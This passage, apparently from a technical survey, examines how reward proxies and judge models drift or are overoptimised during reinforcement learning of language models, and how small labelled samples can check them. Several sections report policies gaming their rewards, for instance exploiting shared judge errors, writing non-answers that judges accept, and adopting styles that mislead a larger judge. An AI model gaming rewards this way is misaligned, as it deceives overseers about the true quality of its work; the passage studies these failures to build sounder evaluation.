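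For every pair, the proxy also computes an uncertainty u, which rises as the pair becomes less like its training data. Xu and colleagues exclude from u any doubt about which of two nearly equal responses is better, because more labels can't reduce it. Training uses the proxy's prediction unless u exceeds a threshold, in which case DeepSeek-R1 picks a winner or declares a tie. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its average difference from the other three.

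On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the proxy alone was right on 87.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for the same number of random pairs. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge, so it is fairer to compare the two methods at equal time. In about 540 seconds, choosing pairs by uncertainty reached 90.6% and choosing them at random reached 89.1%.

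The effect on trained policies was less clear. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with no calls to DeepSeek-R1, 29.8% with the most uncertain 18% of pairs sent to it, and 28.5% with a similar share chosen at random. But with 6% of pairs sent at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no calls, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

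Routing also doesn't recalibrate the proxy. Each verdict affects only the current update and is never used to train the proxy, although Xu and colleagues suggest adding that training. The run with the 18% share needed 21,363 verdicts for about 20,000 prompts, which is feasible when a model supplies them but not when a physician does.

### Why confident errors escape

Uncertainty rules work only if the proxy tends to be uncertain where it is wrong. The judge that gave 18 out of 18 to a note with five invented vital signs showed no sign of uncertainty. Such a note looks like any other complete note, so a measure of distance from the training data would probably not flag it either.

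Asking several judges doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) divides each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Disagreement between judges reflects only the specific parts. Averaging the judges' scores cancels those parts but leaves the shared error.

Suppose five judges have individual errors with a standard deviation of 2 points and a shared error with a standard deviation of 10. Their scores for an output will typically differ by about 2 points, but their average will be off by about 10. If a second group of five judges has no shared error and individual errors with a standard deviation of 10, their scores will differ by about 9 points, but their average will be off by only about 4.5. A rule that sends outputs to an expert when judges disagree would send the second group's outputs and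 trust the first group's average scores, which are less accurate.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all five judges give a note 90 points, the scores are the same whether the note deserves 90 or 50. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as a true label, or an additional assumption about the errors.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found shared errors of this kind in practice. It describes five ways in which policies exploited an ensemble of reward models because every member scored the change as an improvement. One response format appeared in about 8% of the preference data but in roughly half of the trained policy's outputs. According to the paper, this happens because optimisation takes the policy far from the training data, where ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty.

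Disagreement may be a weak guide even without optimisation. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used three uncertainty rules to choose 4,096 comparisons of summaries, and none clearly beat random choice. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspected the members were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained model. Asghari and colleagues later had much more success with an ensemble.

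### Which labels teach the most

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) gives a theoretical case for uncertainty rules. Its algorithm requests a human label only when the features of two responses differ in a direction where earlier labels leave the reward uncertain. The number of labels is then at most of order d²/Δ², ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and Δ is the gap in reward between the best response and the next best. The guarantee assumes the reward is a linear function of known features. A proxy with the wrong features can have low estimated uncertainty where its rewards are wrong, and the rule would then skip the labels needed to correct it.

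Researchers also disagree about which uncertain pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues found pairs with very different rewards more useful. They collected responses from 30 models, chose two per prompt for a judge to compare, and used the comparisons to train both a policy and a new reward model. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model in percentage points.

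| Pairs chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The policy trained directly on the labelled pairs, and it learns little from a pair whose responses are equally good. Training the reward model is closer to recalibration, and for that the most uncertain pairs were about as useful as random ones (Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise).

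Another option is to spread the labels out. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted a proxy to at most a few thousand grades from GPT, then used it to label training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Grading the policy's own responses generally worked better than grading the human-written examples the policy had first learned from. Nearly all of those examples were good, so they taught the proxy little about bad responses.

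Another method is to choose prompts or responses so that every candidate is close to a chosen one in the model's internal representation. With 1,700 grades, this raised the gain on a test of general knowledge from 1.0 to about 1.3 points, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

Like the envelope, this method is meant to provide coverage, but only of what the policy writes before training. In Chen and colleagues' pool of 67,200 responses, an error found in 1.6% of responses would occur about 1,000 times. A well-spread selection could include such an error if the representation separated those responses from the rest, but an invented blood pressure may hardly change a note's representation.

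## Updating the proxy at every training step

Experts can grade only a few outputs, but a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem with very little computation. Every output can then have a true label, and a proxy can learn from each batch as soon as the policy generates it. The proxy is still useful because the check gives only one score for a whole solution, and the proxy can distribute that score across the individual steps.

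### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer. If a policy writes nine correct lines of algebra and makes a mistake in the tenth, all ten lines get a reward of zero. A *process reward* scores each step, so training can encourage the nine good lines and discourage the bad one.

Labeling each step of a solution takes far more work than labeling its final answer. Either a person reads every line, or a program finishes the solution many times from each point and counts the successes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that the automated method needs about ten times as many sampled solutions. Collecting these labels at every training step would be impractical, so their method, PRIME, derives step rewards from a model that learns only from final answers.

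### How PRIME derives a step reward

PRIME starts with three copies of one language model: the policy, a reference that never changes, and the proxy. The proxy's reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is

r(y_t) = β log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the problem and everything written so far. π_φ and π_ref are the probabilities that the proxy and the reference give to the token, and β is a constant set to 0.05. If the proxy gives a token twice the reference's probability, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

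The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, r(y). Training adjusts the proxy so that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(y)))

fits the checked answers. For example, if the proxy makes each of 500 tokens 4% more probable than the reference does, r(y) is about 0.98 and the predicted chance of a correct answer is 73%. Tokens typical of correct solutions tend to gain probability and tokens typical of wrong ones tend to lose it, although nobody has labelled a step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this approach, found that training on additional step labels brought no further improvement.

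Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the answers and drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The proxy scores every token in the remaining solutions.
4. The proxy trains on the checked answers.
5. The policy trains on the sum of two advantages, one from the checked answers and one from the token rewards.

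The scores in step 3 come from the proxy before it is updated on the current batch. Cui and colleagues also tried rescoring the solutions after the update. The rescored rewards were more accurate, but the policy's results hardly changed, so a delay of one batch seems harmless.

PRIME does not reduce the number of labels needed, and it uses 1,024 checks per step, or about 246,000 over 240 steps. The true reward stays in the training signal throughout, but the proxy's errors can still do damage. Cui and colleagues compare the token rewards to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. That guarantee holds if the added rewards have the same total for every solution to a problem. In PRIME the total is r(y), which varies between solutions, so a wrong solution that the proxy overrates still gets extra reward. The survey *Reinforcement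 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related weakness in which errors in the step rewards add up and a policy can exploit the steps that score too high.

### Frozen and updated versions

To test whether updating helps, Cui and colleagues trained a proxy on 500,000 solutions written by other models, then froze it in one run and updated it at every step in another. Accuracy here means how often the proxy scores a correct solution above a wrong one. The frozen proxy's accuracy started high but gradually fell as the policy changed. The updated proxy's accuracy rose during training, and its policy solved more problems than the one trained with the frozen proxy.

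A third proxy skipped the preliminary training, which used half a million labels on other models' outputs, and started as a copy of the policy's starting model. It outperformed the other two. Cui and colleagues suggest that it benefited from learning only from the current policy's solutions, which would mean that the preliminary training was harmful.

This third proxy starts out identical to the reference, so it initially gives every token a reward of zero. Freezing it at that point would leave only the outcome reward, so ordinary training on checked answers serves as the frozen version. The table compares the accuracy of the updated and frozen versions, in per cent, after 240 steps.

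| | Before training | Checked answers only | With updated step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| Seconds per training step | – | 531 | 680 |

The step rewards made each training step 28% longer, and nearly all of the extra time went to updating the proxy. But PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, so it took about half the time overall. Step rewards also improved three other reinforcement learning algorithms by 1.7 to 3.6 points on average.

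The proxy's size made little difference. With proxies of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on mathematics was 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with frozen proxies, larger ones were much less prone to over-optimization. Constant updating may make size less important, although the checked answers in PRIME's training signal would also limit the harm from a weak proxy.

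### How fast a frozen predictor decays

PRIME compares updating at every step with never updating. *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests an interval in between, for a predictor used to allocate computation. If all of a policy's attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 1%, this happens to 85% of groups of 16 independent attempts. The predictor estimates whether one more attempt, sampled with extra randomness, would turn out differently from the rest.

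Hu and colleagues froze the predictor at the start of training and tested it on later versions of the policy. They measured its accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen problem where the extra attempt helps above one where it doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how much the predictor improved the policy's average accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Predictor | ROC-AUC | Gain in accuracy (points) |
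|---|---|---|
| Frozen, at step 0 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Frozen, at step 150 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Frozen, at step 300 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Refitted every 100 steps | 0.78 | 1.2 |

By step 300, the frozen predictor's ROC-AUC had fallen by six points, but the gain had fallen by only 0.4 points. Hu and colleagues explain that the predictor only has to make a yes-or-no decision, which tolerates moderate errors. Still, 0.4 points is a third of the gain, but it is about as large as the variation between random seeds in their main results, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

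Refitting every 100 steps restored the original accuracy. Each refit took nine minutes on one A100 processor, while 100 training steps took roughly 30 processor-hours, so refitting added about 0.5% to the computation. The nine minutes don't include the extra attempts that supply the network's labels.

These figures probably understate how fast a reward model would lose accuracy. The predictor's output is not used as a reward, so training never pushes the policy towards outputs that the predictor overrates. Its accuracy falls only because the policy changes, much as with the data-selection predictor in MATES. Ye and Benton's policy, which was trained on a score-only proxy, overoptimised against it within 200 steps of every update.

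### Kimi K2's critic

Checks that are easy to run on some tasks might also help with tasks that lack such checks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters. On its Kimi website, the company gives mathematics and competition programming as examples of checkable tasks, and writing a research report as an example of an uncheckable one.

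*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique" reward in which K2 acts as both the policy and the critic. The critic first learns to judge from existing preference data. Two processes then run during reinforcement learning:

- On uncheckable tasks, K2 writes several responses, and the critic compares them in pairs using written rubrics. The resulting ranking provides the reward.
- On checkable tasks, K2 writes solutions and a program or other check supplies the true result. The critic keeps training on these results.

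The critic receives on-policy labels throughout training, but all of them come from tasks whose results can be checked. Moonshot assumes that getting better at judging mathematics and code also makes the critic better at judging essays.

Some skills plausibly carry over from mathematics to essays, such as following an argument or noticing a contradiction. But some of the critic's errors would never be checked. For example, the policy might start padding its essays with confident claims, and the critic might reward this. The new labels in mathematics depend only on whether the answer is right, so they can't show whether padding improves an essay.

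Besides relying on transfer, Moonshot included rules in its rubrics against opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good. The report presents these rules as protection against reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. More labels on mathematics would not remove the rubrics' possible bias towards overconfident answers, which the report attributes to their penalties for disclaimers and hedging.

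### Evidence on transfer

K2 did well on open-ended tasks. In July 2025, it ranked first among open-weight models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. But this result reflects all of K2's training. Isolating the effect of updating the critic would require a second run with a frozen critic, or at least having people compare essays to test whether the updated critic agrees with them more often than its earlier version.

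In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a frozen critic judged proposed improvements to machine-learning programs, voting 16 times on each. Its votes supplied the only reward during policy training, with no experiments, and the policy still improved. However, the critic had learned from ideas of the same general kind, which experiments can check. The result shows that a good critic can work for a while without new labels, but not that a critic trained on mathematics can judge essays.

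Results on creative writing are less encouraging. Reasoning before a verdict often helps judges on other tasks, but *LitBench* (2025) found that it made trained judges of stories worse, even when they learned the reasoning from a much stronger model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked small models whether an intact story or a scrambled version of it was more creative. After training to follow instructions or preferences, most of them performed near chance or preferred the scrambled text. This shows that general training can leave a model unable to make a very easy judgement about writing, but it is only weak evidence about K2's critic, because these models are far smaller than K2 and were trained differently.

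As in Raychev and colleagues' study, accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to a judge's value as a reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to reproduce a larger judge's scores. Judges that reasoned before scoring did only modestly better on a fixed test, but policies trained with them earned very high scores from the larger judge, while policies trained with the other judges overoptimised.

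The policies earned many of those scores by misleading the larger judge. One 8-billion-parameter policy learned a style of answer that also worked on a different judge, and it won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. K2's 85% on the same test is therefore weaker evidence of good writing than the human votes. The reasoning judges also depended on learning from the larger judge's written reasoning. K2's checkable tasks mostly provide results without such reasoning, so its critic may learn less from them.

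Rubrics only partly limit the damage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, each with a list of grading criteria. A frozen judge marked which criteria an answer met, and three stronger models checked its decisions. The table shows the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three models rejected.

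| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weaker medical judge peaked on a separate health benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. A more accurate judge may therefore need updating less often, although each configuration was run only once.

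Even the stronger judge rewarded the wrong things. The three reference models rated the trained policy's medical answers higher on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but rated the untrained model's answers higher on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. Updating K2's critic on mathematics might help it apply a rubric more accurately, but wouldn't add the missing criteria.

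Another option is to train critics on the uncheckable tasks themselves. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does this for creative writing and research reports, using a larger model to judge the critiques and the revisions they lead to. The critics then don't need to transfer from checkable tasks, but the larger model's judgement serves as the true reward.

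### Errors that updating cannot fix

Updating corrects a proxy only if drift is the problem. In *RLVP* (2026), a model acted as its own critic, judging whether its attempts at a task broke certain rules, and those judgements served as a reward. The critic caught every violation but also flagged about 6% of acceptable behaviour, and training made no progress in a setting where all attempts failed. Training failed in the same way with a frozen critic, so changes in the critic did not cause the failure. Training worked with every random seed when a simple program checked the rules instead.

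Errors in the reference signal used to update the proxy are more serious, because every update trains the proxy to reproduce them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small policies on mathematics problems, using language models to judge the answers. The six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the policies to occasionally write non-answers that some judges accept. The policies learned to exploit their judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, but in none on easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted non-answer may be the only rewarded attempt in its group, which gives it a large advantage.

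Policies without the deliberate preparation did not exploit their judges within 300 steps, and their starting model almost never wrote such non-answers. This suggests that a flawed check can look safe for a long time. The researchers could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first from its *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

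With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and passes the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3 (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). In all 12 runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began. A designer could use exposure to audit a low-compute check before training.

Cui and colleagues avoid such false labels by checking answers with an exact rule, although the rule still rewards a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. If the checker is a language model, someone has to repair the checker itself, and one repair may not be enough. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one type of non-answer, and each policy then exploited another type.

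## Checking a proxy with a small labelled sample

Recalibrating in response to drift requires detecting it first. The proxy's own scores can't be used for this, because they keep rising during overoptimisation, so every check needs true labels. A check needs more labels when the true rewards vary more or when the designer wants to catch a smaller drop in true reward.

### The size of a check

Suppose an expert's grades have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a designer wants to know whether the policy has become worse since an earlier checkpoint. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and 80% power, which means catching a real drop of the chosen size four times out of five. The drop then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference (1.96 + 0.84), which gives

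n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of grades per checkpoint, σ is their standard deviation and Δ is the drop. Detecting a 2-point drop takes about 392 grades per checkpoint, and detecting a 1-point drop takes four times as many. With 100 grades, the size of Ye and Benton's checks, the designer can reliably detect only drops of about 4 points or more. A one-sided test, which looks only for drops, reduces the number of grades needed to detect a 2-point drop to about 309 per checkpoint.

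Repeated checks need larger samples. With the two-sided test, each check has a 2.5% chance of showing a drop that isn't there, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is about 40%. Keeping that chance to 5% would take about 670 grades per checkpoint.

Grading both checkpoints on the same prompts lowers these numbers. Some prompts get higher grades than others whichever checkpoint answers them, and this effect cancels when the designer compares the two answers to each prompt. If c is the correlation between the two checkpoints' grades on the same prompt, the requirement falls to 392 × (1 − c), which is 196 when c = 0.5.

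The saving varies a lot between tasks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) analysed human ratings of machine translations. Using different source texts for the two systems raised the variance by an average of 16% on one dataset and 181% on another. By those ratios, reusing prompts would reduce the 392 labels to between 140 and 338. The saving could be larger for chatbots. In the data from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, which would reduce the number of labels to 100 or fewer.

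A fixed set of prompts also lets the designer reuse the earlier checkpoint's grades, as long as the expert's standards stay the same. The policy shouldn't train on these prompts, because it might then improve only on them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Proxy scores take very little compute, but averaging them over more outputs doesn't remove the proxy's bias, so they can't replace the expert entirely. When Gao, Sicilia and Shi compared translation systems using only a language-model judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

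*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small labelled sample to remove the bias:

1. Sample many outputs from the current policy and average their proxy scores. Say that 10,000 outputs average 74.
2. Draw a small random sample from the same policy for the expert to grade. Say that 100 outputs get an average grade of 67 and an average proxy score of 75.
3. Subtract to find the proxy's mean error, which is 67 − 75 = −8.
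4. Add this error to the large average. The estimate is 74 − 8 = 66.

The estimate is one point below the expert's average because the graded outputs seem slightly better than usual, based on their proxy scores. The estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the proxy is.

To see how many labels this saves, give the proxy a weight λ:

estimate = average grade + λ × (proxy average on all outputs − proxy average on graded outputs)

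Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above. If proxy scores are plentiful, their overall average is practically exact, and all the noise comes from the n graded outputs. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ² + λ²σ_p² − 2λρσσ_p) / n

where σ_p is the standard deviation of the proxy scores and ρ is their correlation with the grades. The best weight is λ = ρσ/σ_p, and substituting it leaves

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n

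An estimate from the expert's grades alone would have a variance of σ²/n, so using the proxy reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives sample-size formulas based on this result for several common designs. The table applies the reduction to the check that needed 392 labels.

| Correlation between proxy and grades | Labels saved | Labels per checkpoint |
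|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 357 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 294 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 75 |

A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 49%, or by 39% if there are only 800 extra proxy scores for 200 labels. If the proxy scores vary as much as the grades, fixing the weight λ at 1 makes the estimate worse than the average of the expert's grades alone whenever ρ is below 0.5.

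The method needs a random sample of outputs that the proxy has not trained on. A proxy usually makes smaller errors on its training data, so using labels from that data would make it look too accurate. Collecting labels only where the proxy seemed uncertain would also distort the correction. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies the method to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling scheme. The paper extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

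Very small samples can also cause too many false positives. In simulations by Gao, Sicilia and Shi, the standard test with 20 labels reported a difference that wasn't there 7% to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random sign changes would produce, stayed close to 5%.

The savings from shared prompts and from the proxy also overlap, because both remove variation between easy and hard prompts. Once the prompts are the same, the proxy's savings depend on how well it predicts the *difference* between two outputs. In five of Gao, Sicilia and Shi's six datasets, the best automatic metric saved only 9% to 19% of the labels. Even with the proxy, shared prompts lowered the variance in nearly every comparison.

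### The factor-of-two limit

The correlation tends to be low when the judge is no better than the model it judges. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that in this case no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

In this setting, a costly check gives each output its true score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a judge model also scores it 1 or 0. The aim is to estimate the evaluated model's success rate. The judge's *agreement* is the share of outputs on which its score matches the true one. The theorem assumes that agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the success rate, so the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the evaluated model.

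The proof starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. Dorner and colleagues use it to show that no unbiased method that uses only these scores can be more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. One label combined with the scores can therefore give as much precision as at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. They then use calculus to find the largest ρ² that the assumption allows. It approaches one half when the model and the judge are both nearly perfect and the judge catches every wrong answer.

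An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the truth on 95. In the best case, the judge rejects all five wrong answers and five right ones. Its approvals are then always correct, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.47, and each label gives as much precision as 1.9 labels would without the judge. If the success rate and the agreement were both 80%, the figure would be 1.6.

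If 95% of the answers were right, the judge could also reach 95% agreement by approving everything, but its scores would carry no information. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a saving or a small bias. The average of the judge's agreement rates on right and wrong answers is a better indication of its value.

The limit is even lower if the model correctly answers every question the judge would, and others too. Each label used with the judge is then equivalent to at most 1.125 labels used without it. Without correction, such a judge ranks better models lower, because it marks the model's correct answers wrong on questions the judge itself would get wrong.

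Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on existing benchmarks by calculating the correlation between true and judged scores. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 70B served as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4 was the judge on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when strong judges scored the much weaker Llama-2 7B on MMLU. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects rarely helped. With Claude judging GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects.

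Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts improved the results, but the saving in labels stayed below a factor of two when Llama-3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The saving can be larger if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. With half as many mistakes, the limit is a factor of four. A judge could be this accurate on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

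Later work suggests that adding judges is unlikely to overcome the limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models did no better than its best member. The nine verdicts were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

A newer judge doesn't guarantee a high correlation with human votes either. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human votes on chatbot answers. If wins and errors were evenly split between the two answers, the correlation would be about 0.37, and using the judge would require about 13% fewer human labels. The paper's remedy is to predict where the judge will agree with people and use only those verdicts.

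The theorem applies only when the true score is either right or wrong. If the true score is instead an expert's grade out of 100, the saving is still ρ², but the theorem does not guarantee that ρ² is below one half.

### Choosing a proxy before training

A labelled sample can also help a designer choose between proxies. The only sure way to compare them is to train a policy against each one, which takes far too much compute to do routinely. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a policy against each of nine reward models to learn which quick tests predict the result. They call their benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations.

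The experiment had four stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. For every prompt, its favourite became the preferred response, and another one, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected response.
3. The team trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.
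4. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three untrained models.

The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

The quick tests used 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 well-known models, and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each whose correctness a program could check. Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics across 12 domains. The best predictor of a policy's Arena score was one of the simplest metrics, the share of human preferences that the reward model predicted correctly. Its correlation with the Arena score was 0.77. Giving more weight to the categories where a reward model did worst raised the correlation to 0.80,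 perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 models overall barely correlated with the result. Training compares responses to the same prompt, and a reward model can rank whole models correctly while often choosing the wrong response. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the Arena scores of these policies.

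With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the highest of many correlations, so it is probably an overestimate for the same reason that a winning proxy score is. DPO used a fixed set of responses from the starting model, so the policies had little chance to find new outputs that the reward models overrated. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to pick a good initial proxy than about how long the proxy will last.

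### Measuring a policy and training one

Prediction-powered inference corrects the proxy's average score, which does not help training. In the example above, the correction lowers every proxy score by 8 points, so the advantages stay the same. The designer learns that the proxy overestimates the policy's reward by 8 points on average, but not which outputs it overrates.

The saving in labels depends on ρ², so a proxy with a correlation of −0.7 is as useful for measurement as one with +0.7. But training on a negatively correlated proxy would push the policy in the wrong direction.

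Landesberg measured how much a proxy's usefulness can differ between estimating an average and choosing a response. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response it scored highest out of each four captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Much of the overall correlation came from recognising which prompts tended to get good responses, which helps to estimate an average but not to choose between responses to the same prompt.

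The judge also gave identical scores to about two-thirds of the pairs it should have told apart. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two responses directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%, although some of those pairs were very easy. The study covered only a single choice by a fixed judge and involved no policy training.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to training either. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned proxies closed most of the performance gap with as little as a twentieth of the grades, because a proxy can apply what it learns from each grade to many other outputs.

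### Why a check expires

A correction is valid only for the policy that produced the graded outputs. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary greatly between models, so each model needs a new estimate of that bias. The same applies to each checkpoint during training, since it is in effect a new model.

Suppose the designer from the earlier example measures an error of −8 and keeps using it to correct later proxy scores. Two hundred steps later, the average proxy score has risen from 74 to 84, while the true average has fallen from 66 to 60. The old correction gives an estimate of 76, so the designer believes the true average has risen by 10 points when it has fallen by 6.

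*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for the judge's errors that has some guarantees when the distribution of outputs changes. The correction relies on the judge's accuracy on good outputs (sensitivity) and on bad outputs (specificity). Training against the judge can change these rates, because it makes the bad outputs that the judge accepts more common. A random sample can also miss a rare error that later training makes common, so even an accurate estimate of the current average is little help in predicting the next few hundred steps.

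The saving in labels shrinks as the proxy drifts. Each checkpoint needs 200 labels when the correlation is 0.7 but 357 if it falls to 0.3, so a budget based on the proxy's early accuracy will be too small once it drifts. It is safer to plan for the full 392 and treat any saving as extra precision.

The designer can add the labels from a check to the next proxy's training data, but only after using them to test the current proxy. Testing the next proxy then requires new labels.
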